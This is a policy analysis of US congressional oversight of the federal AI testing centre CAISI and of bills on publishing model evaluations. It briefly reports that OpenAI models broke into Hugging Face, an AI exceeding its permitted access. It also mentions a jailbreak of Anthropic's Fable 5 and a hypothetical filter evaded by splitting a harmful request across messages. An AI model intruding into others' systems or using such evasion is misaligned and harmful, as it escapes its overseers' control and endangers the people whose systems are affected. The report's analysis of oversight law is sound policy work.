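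Congress has a slower process for releasing classified material. The House Intelligence Committee can vote to release it, and the president then has five days to object. If the president objects, the full House can override the objection. The committee published a memo on FBI surveillance this way in 2018. President Trump did not object, so this does not show how the House would treat a finding that the White House wanted to keep secret.

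### What members have asked about CAISI

The House Science Committee's research subcommittee questioned Kratsios on 14 January 2026 about the White House's AI Action Plan. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that he gave few details about the administration's plans for AI legislation. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, said he would introduce a bill to make CAISI permanent and praised its published report on DeepSeek.

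Obernolte called CAISI's model evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Kratsios supported making CAISI permanent but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Neither seems to have raised publishing results on American models.

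According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing, one member, Lofgren, did bring up an American model by name, asking whether federal agencies were still paying for xAI's chatbot Grok while it was generating non-consensual sexual images. Her question was about purchasing, not testing, and Kratsios said he was not personally involved in the decision. CAISI announced its testing agreement with xAI four months later.

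The July hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Kratsios agreed CAISI needed more resources because experts can earn much more in industry. Obernolte said the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, ten times its appropriation, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He treated the break-in as a reason to fund testing. FedScoop does not report any member asking what CAISI's earlier tests of OpenAI's models had found, or whether they gave any warning of the break-in.

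On 1 December the same subcommittee held another AI hearing, which the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists as "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". Judging by its title, it was about the benefits of AI.

Members asked more pointed questions by letter. Within weeks of reports that CAISI had stopped publishing, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In his letter of 30 June, released by his office as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He set no deadline and requested no document.

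Khanna, the ranking member of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set a deadline of 1 September in his August letter about the halt to CAISI's reports. He also asked about Chinese models, CAISI's vacant directorship, and why the centre had removed documentation about its agreements with companies. The Wall Street Journal had already provided part of the answer in June, when it reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement while the executive order was being completed. The Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

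*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Jim Banks, reproduces his 5 August letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The letter is about models that companies use internally before release, or never release. Banks asked what information about them was most critical to public safety, and requested a staff briefing within 60 days, which would inform his office but not the public.

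The Associated Press mentioned Congress's questions in a November article about the centre but reported no answer. No committee appears to have publicly asked for CAISI's results on a named American model. In their letters, members of Congress mostly ask why the centre stopped publishing or how officials make decisions. Members of both parties have asked for publication in general, which is easy to ignore. If a committee asked for a particular report, NIST would have to produce it or give a reason for refusing.

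### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The government's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how little Congress may learn even when a test result seems to have serious consequences. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models were unusually good at hacking and had not released them widely. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against cyber misuse. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. The government does not seem to have confirmed this.

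On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

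Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and the company does not ship them abroad.

What the government had found is still unclear, and the accounts differ:

| Account | Reason for the order |
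|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter, as Reuters read it | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models |
| Lutnick's letter, as Bloomberg read it | None beyond the laws that it cited |
| Anthropic | A way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), which the company considered minor |
| An unnamed senior official | Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities |

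Bloomberg's reading comes from The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The two news agencies' accounts may differ little, since the laws that Lutnick cited concern use by foreign military intelligence. The official spoke to Fox Business (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic gave the most detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said it had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak, which turned up a few simple, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models Suddenly Go Offline* reported that, according to Anthropic, the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an interest in making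 the problem sound small, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's.

CAISI's own evaluation, apparently done days before the shutdown, would help to settle the matter. The order looks like a political decision if CAISI's testers found the same jailbreak and judged it tolerable, but it is easier to defend if they missed it, or found it and warned against release. According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the models, lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, so the public cannot learn the American result from the company either.

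The Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says the restrictions were lifted after a review of the national security concerns. The shutdown had lasted 18 days. Press accounts name more than a dozen people who took part in the decisions or the talks, including the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, but none names a member of Congress whom officials briefed.

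Five Democratic senators complained about this on 3 August. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, described the original concern as "undisclosed" and argued that the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who would normally be among the first members to hear about a secret threat. He may have known about the concern, since "undisclosed" may only mean that the public had not been told.

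The senators gave six officials 30 days to answer nine questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, what role CAISI plays, and how the government records the changes it asks developers to make to their models, to comply with FOIA and other records laws. They did not ask for the evidence of the jailbreak or for CAISI's test results.

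The Export Control Reform Act gives some members a stronger tool than a letter. If the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks, Commerce must share information it obtains under the act with that committee. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren had already invoked the act to demand an explanation, by 12 January 2026, for sales of Nvidia chips to China, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Warren is the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, but she did not sign the August letter.

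A request under the act would probably cover what Anthropic gave Commerce during the June negotiations. It is less certain to cover CAISI's earlier tests, which the centre ran under a voluntary agreement rather than the act. Members could not publish confidential submissions unless the full committee decided that withholding them was against the national interest.

The public learned about the episode from a company statement, leaked copies of the letter and unnamed officials. The government has not published the finding that led it to act.

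### The Senate inquiry into OpenAI

Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. He directed his questions to OpenAI, which built the models involved, rather than to CAISI.

Congress can investigate a private company more easily than an agency. OpenAI cannot claim executive privilege, and protecting a trade secret is not a legal ground for defying a congressional subpoena. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company, but it largely excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf. OpenAI also has business reasons to cooperate with senators who may write the rules for its industry.

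A congressional inquiry into an AI company can produce a good account of what the company did, and perhaps a copy of the government's findings. CAISI shares its results with developers, so a committee that could not get an evaluation from NIST could subpoena OpenAI's copy. A confidentiality clause in the testing agreement would not defeat the subpoena, but classification might, at least until the committee arranged for cleared staff to receive the document. There is no public evidence that Hawley has asked for a copy of an evaluation.

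In response to the summer's incidents, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

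### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won the House in November and will take over its committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lofgren is in line to replace Brian Babin, a Republican, as chair of the Science Committee. House committees can issue subpoenas without the agreement of the Senate or the president.

The new majority could therefore demand CAISI's evaluations of American models, but it is unclear whether it will. According to FedScoop, Lofgren's oversight plans begin with research grants, withheld science funding and the reorganization of the Environmental Protection Agency's research office. She names AI as a priority for legislation, alongside quantum technology and fusion. She has supported more money for CAISI, and her district includes part of Silicon Valley, but neither fact is strong evidence of whether she would publish an embarrassing finding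 about a Californian company.

Other House Democrats may be keener to scrutinise CAISI. If the new House re-creates Khanna's select committee with subpoena power and he becomes its chair, he could follow his unanswered questions with a subpoena. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won. Such a committee would have more time for CAISI than the Science Committee, which oversees almost all federal research.

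## The House bill to write the US centre into law

Congress could decide by statute what CAISI must publish, instead of asking for one report at a time. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced further than any other bill on the centre. The House Science Committee approved it without opposition on 25 June 2026. The bill would give the centre a legal basis and allow its director to publish evaluations of American models, but would not require the director to publish any. One phrase in its confidentiality clause might also let a developer block publication.

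### Where the bill stands

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June, after promising it in January. The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has four original cosponsors, including the committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

A week later the committee replaced the whole text, passed three further amendments and approved the result by 29 votes to none. Members withdrew four other amendments, including two in which Obernolte proposed raising the centre's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and lifting a cap of 15 on technical experts hired at special rates of pay. Babin also wanted more money but put the question off so as not to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Going by the descriptions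 in the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, none of the seven amendments concerned disclosure.

The bill does not seem to have moved since the committee vote, which is the latest action listed in the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker (*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

Supporters could still attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, to which Congress often adds unrelated measures. H.R. 9363 would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of a defence bill. The House passed its version of this year's defence bill on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but that version probably does not include H.R. 9363. Members had to submit floor amendments by 5 p.m. on 18 June, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026).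 Obernolte introduced his bill that same day, so someone would have had to file it as an amendment that day too. There is no known report that anyone did.

The Senate has not passed its own defence bill, and a motion to begin debate failed in July. In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that the final defence bill and the defence spending bill would "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four bills whose language members wanted to add to the final text, all about exports of AI chips or the equipment for making them.

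If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9363 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and someone must introduce it again. Democrats will control the committees of both chambers in the next Congress (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). That won't necessarily hurt the bill, which has Democratic cosponsors. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who wrote one of the adopted amendments, now co-chairs a caucus of more than two dozen House members who plan to help write AI legislation.

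### A duty to test and permission to publish

The House Science Committee's replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), is numbered differently from the earlier draft, and people discussing the bill may cite either version. The rule on publication moved from (c)(5) to (c)(6), and the annual report moved from (h) to (i).

Paragraph (c)(1)(B) would require the director to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with companies outside "foreign adversary" countries, a category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The evaluations could be classified or unclassified and would cover risks to national or economic security, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Whitesides's change, in the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), adds models' ability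 to do AI research on their own, where the director considers this practicable.

Under (c)(1)(C), the director would also have to evaluate "covered" AI systems from the United States and adversary countries. Officials would have 180 days to publish a definition of a covered system, based on capabilities that matter for security. The bill doesn't set a number of evaluations or name any models, and subsection (g) gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. If an American developer declined to sign an agreement, CAISI could test only what the company had already released.

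Under (c)(6), the director "may" make an evaluation public "as the Director determines appropriate". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take only specific actions that the law requires. The bill does not require the director to release any evaluation, so a journalist or researcher could not use it to force a release in court.

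The bill would not undo the reported White House instruction to pause CAISI's reports either. A director could argue that the statute leaves that decision to the centre, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days, and it could remove his successors as easily under this bill.

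The definition of a covered system is the only thing the bill would require officials to publish. The House draft of 16 June also required the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the centre helps to develop. The committee removed that requirement, although its record describes the replacement text as making "conforming and technical changes".

Another weakness in the drafting of (c)(6) is that it covers evaluations conducted under (c)(1)(C), but the voluntary agreements come under (c)(1)(B). A developer that objected to publication might argue that a test under an agreement falls outside the power to publish. This argument is probably wrong, because subsection (f)(2) refers to publications about evaluations under any part of (c)(1) and requires them to go through NIST's usual internal review where practicable. CAISI has also published evaluations for years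 without a statute.

### The consent clause

Subsection (e) exempts from FOIA any "information shared with or provided to the Director by a covered entity" for the centre's work. It cites Exemption 3 by number, as Congress has required of new secrecy laws since 2009. NIST could therefore refuse a request without showing that the information was commercial or that its release would do harm.

The same subsection forbids making the information public unless the company that supplied it consents. This goes further than an ordinary FOIA exemption, which usually allows an agency to withhold a record rather than requiring it to. The ban has no time limit and no exception for emergencies, so CAISI could not publish a developer's safeguard design without consent, even if the director thought the public urgently needed to see it.

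Whoever supplied the information has the right to consent to its publication. A "covered entity" is any organisation with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate a covered system, so the term includes independent testers as well as AI companies. If METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, gave CAISI its own report on an OpenAI model, the bill would let METR consent to publication without asking OpenAI. However, METR's contract with OpenAI might well require OpenAI's permission.

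### One evaluation, read two ways

Suppose an American company called Larkfield signs an agreement and lets CAISI test an unreleased model called Alder. Larkfield supplies login details, a version of the model without safeguards, and a paper explaining how its filter detects requests for help with hacking. CAISI's staff write 100 hacking tasks, and Alder completes 62. The staff also find that the filter misses a harmful request if the user splits it across several messages.

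What CAISI may publish depends on what Larkfield "shared with or provided to" the director. That phrase might cover only the things Larkfield handed over, or it might also cover what CAISI learned by testing them.

| Part of the evaluation | If the clause covers only what Larkfield handed over | If it also covers results from testing Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Login details, unprotected model, paper on the filter | Larkfield must consent | Larkfield must consent |
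| The 100 tasks | CAISI may publish | CAISI may publish |
| The score of 62 | CAISI may publish | Larkfield must consent |
| The weakness in the filter | CAISI may publish what does not reveal the contents of Larkfield's paper | Larkfield must consent |

CAISI would have the clearest right to publish the tasks but the least reason to, because developers could train their next models on the published tasks and spoil the test.

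Larkfield's lawyers would argue that if Alder runs on Larkfield's computers, every answer the testers receive is information that the company provided. They would say the same of the score, which is a count of those answers. They could add that a broad reading would not make the power to publish meaningless, because the director could still publish evaluations of Chinese models and of American models whose developers agreed.

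The wording of the clause favours CAISI, because its staff work out the scores themselves rather than receiving them from a company. In the 1969 hearing-aid case, the judge treated test results as the agency's own even though private manufacturers had made the devices. Congress can also protect results explicitly, as it did in the law on cooperative research agreements, which has a separate rule for information that the joint work produces. H.R. 9363 has no such rule.

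Winning this argument would not guarantee publication. Larkfield could refuse to sign unless the agreement gave it a veto, and the bill does not forbid the director from accepting that term. If NIST signed the agreement as a cooperative research agreement, the five-year protection for joint results might also apply. Because a company can sue to stop a release, a cautious director might ask for consent every time.

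The meaning of the phrase would still matter to someone filing a FOIA request. If the clause covers only what Larkfield handed over, NIST would need another exemption to withhold the score. If it covers test results too, NIST could withhold the score under Exemption 3, and a challenge would almost certainly fail.

### Who else could learn the result

The clause forbids making information public, but CAISI could still share it inside the government. The director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

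Under subsection (h), the director could share information with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. UK AISI could therefore receive Larkfield's paper on its filter. An American consent rule does not bind the British government, so CAISI would need a promise of confidentiality from its British partner, which the bill does not require it to get.

The director could also tell Congress, because the clause restricts only disclosure to the public. If a committee subpoenaed the Alder report, it could therefore reject the consent clause as a reason to withhold it, though the administration might still claim privilege.

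The bill would require the Commerce Secretary, not the centre's director, to report each year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The report would cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and describe new capabilities that could affect national security. The Secretary could meet all these requirements without naming an American model or giving a score.

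### Models tested without their makers' help

CAISI would face no such barrier with most Chinese models. Companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so CAISI can download a model and run it on its own computers. The developer has shared nothing with the director, so the consent clause does not apply. CAISI could immediately publish a weakness it found in a Chinese competitor's product, even though Larkfield might be able to keep the same weakness in its filter private.

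The difference comes from how CAISI gets the model, not from the developer's nationality. CAISI could download an American model with public weights, or buy access to a released one, and publish the results without the developer's consent. Larkfield could hardly claim that it had provided Alder to the director for the centre's work if it was selling Alder to everyone. Its terms of service might restrict what customers publish, but that would be a contract dispute, not a question about this bill.

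If CAISI tested only released models, though, it could not find problems before release. It also would not get versions with the safeguards removed, which show most clearly what a model can do. The evaluations it could publish most freely would therefore tend to be less informative.

### The ban on regulatory use and the five-year limit

Subsection (e) also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using a company's information "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". Developers have reason to want this protection, because the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

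If the bill had been law, Commerce could not have relied on documents that Anthropic gave to CAISI. It could have relied on CAISI's own discovery of a jailbreak only if a company's information excludes test results, which is also the condition for publishing Larkfield's score. Otherwise, the government would have to ignore its own evidence when it regulates. Commerce would therefore have a strong reason to argue for the narrower meaning of a company's information, even if it did not want to publish anything.

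The ban resembles one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 but is broader. The 2015 act protects companies' "lawful activities" and lets agencies use shared information to develop certain cybersecurity rules. H.R. 9363 has neither limit. A company's consent would lift the ban on publication but not the ban on regulatory use.

The committee also deleted a sentence from the June draft that preserved existing duties to report information to federal and state agencies. Without it, a developer might argue that a state cannot act on an incident report if the developer has also sent the report to CAISI. A court would probably reject this argument, since the state got its copy from the developer under state law, but the deleted sentence would have settled the matter.

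The whole section, including the consent clause, would expire five years after enactment. The bill does not specify what would then happen to information that companies had already supplied. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let the government keep export-licence records secret after the statute protecting them had lapsed, but in that case the president had kept the statute's rules in force under emergency powers. Developers could still rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, which do not expire.

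### Other bills to establish the centre

H.R. 9363 is one of several attempts to write the centre into law. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft is nearly 270 pages long and would establish the centre, limit state laws on frontier models and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government.

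In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. It would require federal science agencies to release at least 20 datasets to the public, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Obernolte also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on *H.R. 8516* (U.S. House, 2026), which appears to be the American Leadership in AI Act.

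| Bill | Furthest step | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), 2026 | House committee approved it, 29–0 | Establish the centre with $20 million a year; let the director publish evaluations |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Discussion draft | Establish the centre with $100 million a year for 2027–2029; require incident reports to the government |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), 2026 | Introduced | Establish the centre; require public datasets |
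| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), 2026 | Introduced | Establish the centre as part of a wider AI package |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), 2024 | House committee approved it | Establish a centre to evaluate AI systems' robustness, resilience and safety |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Senate committee approved it by voice vote | Earlier version of the 2026 Senate bill |

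The FedScoop and MeriTalk articles mention no duty to publish test results in the draft or the Senate bill, but they are short and could easily have left one out. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to write the centre into law, but both bills lapsed when that Congress ended. The House committee approved another in 2026. Neither chamber has passed one.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported the idea early and are among the endorsers listed on the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). A statute would give them a stable testing office with no power to regulate them, so their support does not show how they would react if the office had to publish its findings.

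### Would companies stop sharing?

The main argument for the consent clause is that CAISI depends on companies' goodwill. No law makes Larkfield hand over an unreleased model or explain its filter. If its lawyers feared that details of either might be made public, the company could offer less or stop taking part. The government would know less about dangerous models, and the public would gain nothing, because there would be no findings to publish.

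Businesses make the same argument about cyberattacks. On 1 November, 35 trade associations asked Congress to extend the 2015 information-sharing act, which expires on 11 December. They argued that companies share information about threats quickly because of "the legal certainty" the act provides, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The associations have an interest in legal protection, and a company reporting an attack on itself differs from one whose product is being tested. But it is reasonable to expect companies to share more when they know what will happen to the information.

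This is a good argument for protecting what Larkfield hands over, but a weaker one for letting the company veto CAISI's conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024, when they had no special statute to protect them, only Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. They had other reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and good relations with a government that can restrict their exports and buy their products.

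The British experience also suggests that companies tolerate some publicity. UK AISI depends on voluntary access too, yet it has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models, and Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents list several weaknesses the institute found. But the companies may have approved these disclosures in advance, so this does not show that they would accept publication against their wishes.

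Some members of Congress would remove the problem by making testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that voluntary testing is no substitute for government review. A company that must provide its model cannot threaten to withhold it, although it could still choose to do only what the law requires.

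A less drastic change would keep weaknesses confidential for a limited time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Congress could let CAISI publish Alder's score immediately and the filter's weakness after a similar delay, while keeping Larkfield's paper confidential. Whoever reintroduces the bill in January could do most of this by adding a sentence to subsection (e) to specify that the centre's own findings are not information provided by a covered entity.

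## The FRONTIER Act and publication by developers

H.R. 9363 would let CAISI's director decide whether to publish a finding. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require AI companies to publish assessments of their own models, and would require the largest companies to hire outside assessors and publish the assessors' reports. The public would learn much more from the FRONTIER Act than from H.R. 9363. But the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, and it would require the government to publish a finding about a named American model only after an emergency order.

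### Where the bill stands

The bill grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

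Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more Republican sponsors and one more Democrat, and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. There is no known report that the committee held the hearing.

Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She released a summary on 19 November but had not released the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic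 leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Like H.R. 9363, the July bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The only full text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, though the bill's successor may differ.

### Which companies it would cover

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A company's duties would increase with its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

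| Category | Size | What it would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | A transparency report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also its framework for managing risk, and a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also an outside assessor's report, at least every six months |

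A company counts as very large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that spent $15 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would not need an outside assessor, however dangerous the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly count as very large.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

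### The report that comes with a new model

A developer would have to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer carried out under its framework, and the results. It would also state the extent of any third-party involvement.

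A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Larkfield, the invented company in the example of the House bill on the centre, would have to publish its own results for its model Alder. It might also have to publish CAISI's score of 62 hacking tasks out of 100, depending on its framework, which must explain how the company uses a third party to assess risk. If the framework names CAISI's tests as part of that process, the score is arguably the result of an assessment under the framework, which Larkfield would have to publish. Larkfield could avoid this by writing a framework that relies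 on a private tester and treats government testing as separate. The bill does not define "third party", so the under secretary might be able to settle the question by regulation.

Smaller developers could more easily avoid publishing assessments. They would have to publish a transparency report but would not need a framework, and without a framework they may have no assessments that the report must include.

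The bill would not require a report on some models, and would let companies postpone publishing reports on others. Under its definition, a company has not deployed a model if it only uses the model internally or shares it mainly for evaluation, as companies do with CAISI. If a company releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can send the report to the under secretary and postpone publication until a wider release. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos might have qualified.

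The bill would forbid a developer from knowingly including an inaccurate statement in the report or giving a false impression. A company that published reassuring results but left out alarming ones could therefore break the law, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

### The outside assessor

Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and fixes keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

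The developer must give the IVO the unredacted documents, staff access and systems it reasonably needs, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Suppose Larkfield's IVO finished a report on 1 March. It would send the report to Larkfield and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The deadlines would then run as follows:

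- By 15 March, Larkfield tells the IVO how it will fix the problems that the IVO found.
- Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
- By 31 March, Larkfield sends the under secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report.

The public would thus see the report but not necessarily the IVO's view of the company's response. The duty to publish also covers only regular reports. If the IVO later concluded that Larkfield's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the under secretary, but nobody would have to publish it. Readers might have to wait up to six months for the next regular report. Until then, the latest report on Larkfield's website would be one in which the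 IVO had called the safeguards adequate.

If the bill became law in mid-2027, the first report might not be due until 2029. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that first licence, so an administration that disliked the system could delay it indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

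### Redactions and who may challenge them

A developer could black out parts of the IVO's report "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe and justify each redaction.

The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" will probably matter most. If the IVO found that Alder's filter misses harmful requests split across several messages, Larkfield could reasonably redact how the trick works. It would find it harder to justify removing the fact that the filter has a serious weakness. Even a heavily redacted report would probably show that the IVO found something, because the company must explain what kind of information it removed.

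Under the bill, only the under secretary, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that have joined the scheme could challenge a redaction, so members of the public could not. The under secretary would then have 30 days to review the passage, privately if necessary, and decide whether the redaction was proper, even if the under secretary had made the challenge.

State officials might have to object without knowing what a company had removed. One provision would send them the redacted copy. Another would let them receive the unredacted reports that IVOs submit to the under secretary, but a separate clause on access to unredacted material mentions only the under secretary and the US Attorney General. The IVO would know what was missing and could refer a violation to prosecutors, although it might hesitate to report its own client.

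Redactions in the developer's transparency report would get less scrutiny. The developer would have to justify them and send the under secretary an unredacted copy, but the review process would not apply, and the redactions would not have to be limited to what is "reasonably necessary".

A developer that broke the publication rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A company that refused to publish an IVO's report for a year would risk up to $365 million in penalties. Courts could also order publication. Only the US Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general could sue, not private citizens.

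### What the Commerce Department would keep

The under secretary would receive a good deal that the public would not.

| Document | What the public would get |
|---|---|
| Regular IVO report | A summary and a redacted copy |
| Supplemental IVO report and the IVO's opinion on fixes | Nothing required |
| Developer's report of a critical safety incident, due within 72 hours | Nothing required; Congress would get anonymised totals |
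| Developer's summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing required |

Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model. From January 2028 the under secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report on these incidents. The information would be "anonymized and aggregated", and the report would leave out trade secrets and anything that might compromise security. There are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company was involved. This would give officials a reason to keep the descriptions vague.

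A journalist who wanted more would have to use FOIA, but section 5(r) of the bill would exempt IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials "from disclosure under section 552 of title 5" (FOIA). Section 5(r) does not cite the specific Exemption 3 paragraph, as new secrecy laws have had to do since 2009, so read literally it does not qualify under that exemption. The House bill on the centre cites the right paragraph, so the omission may be a drafting mistake.

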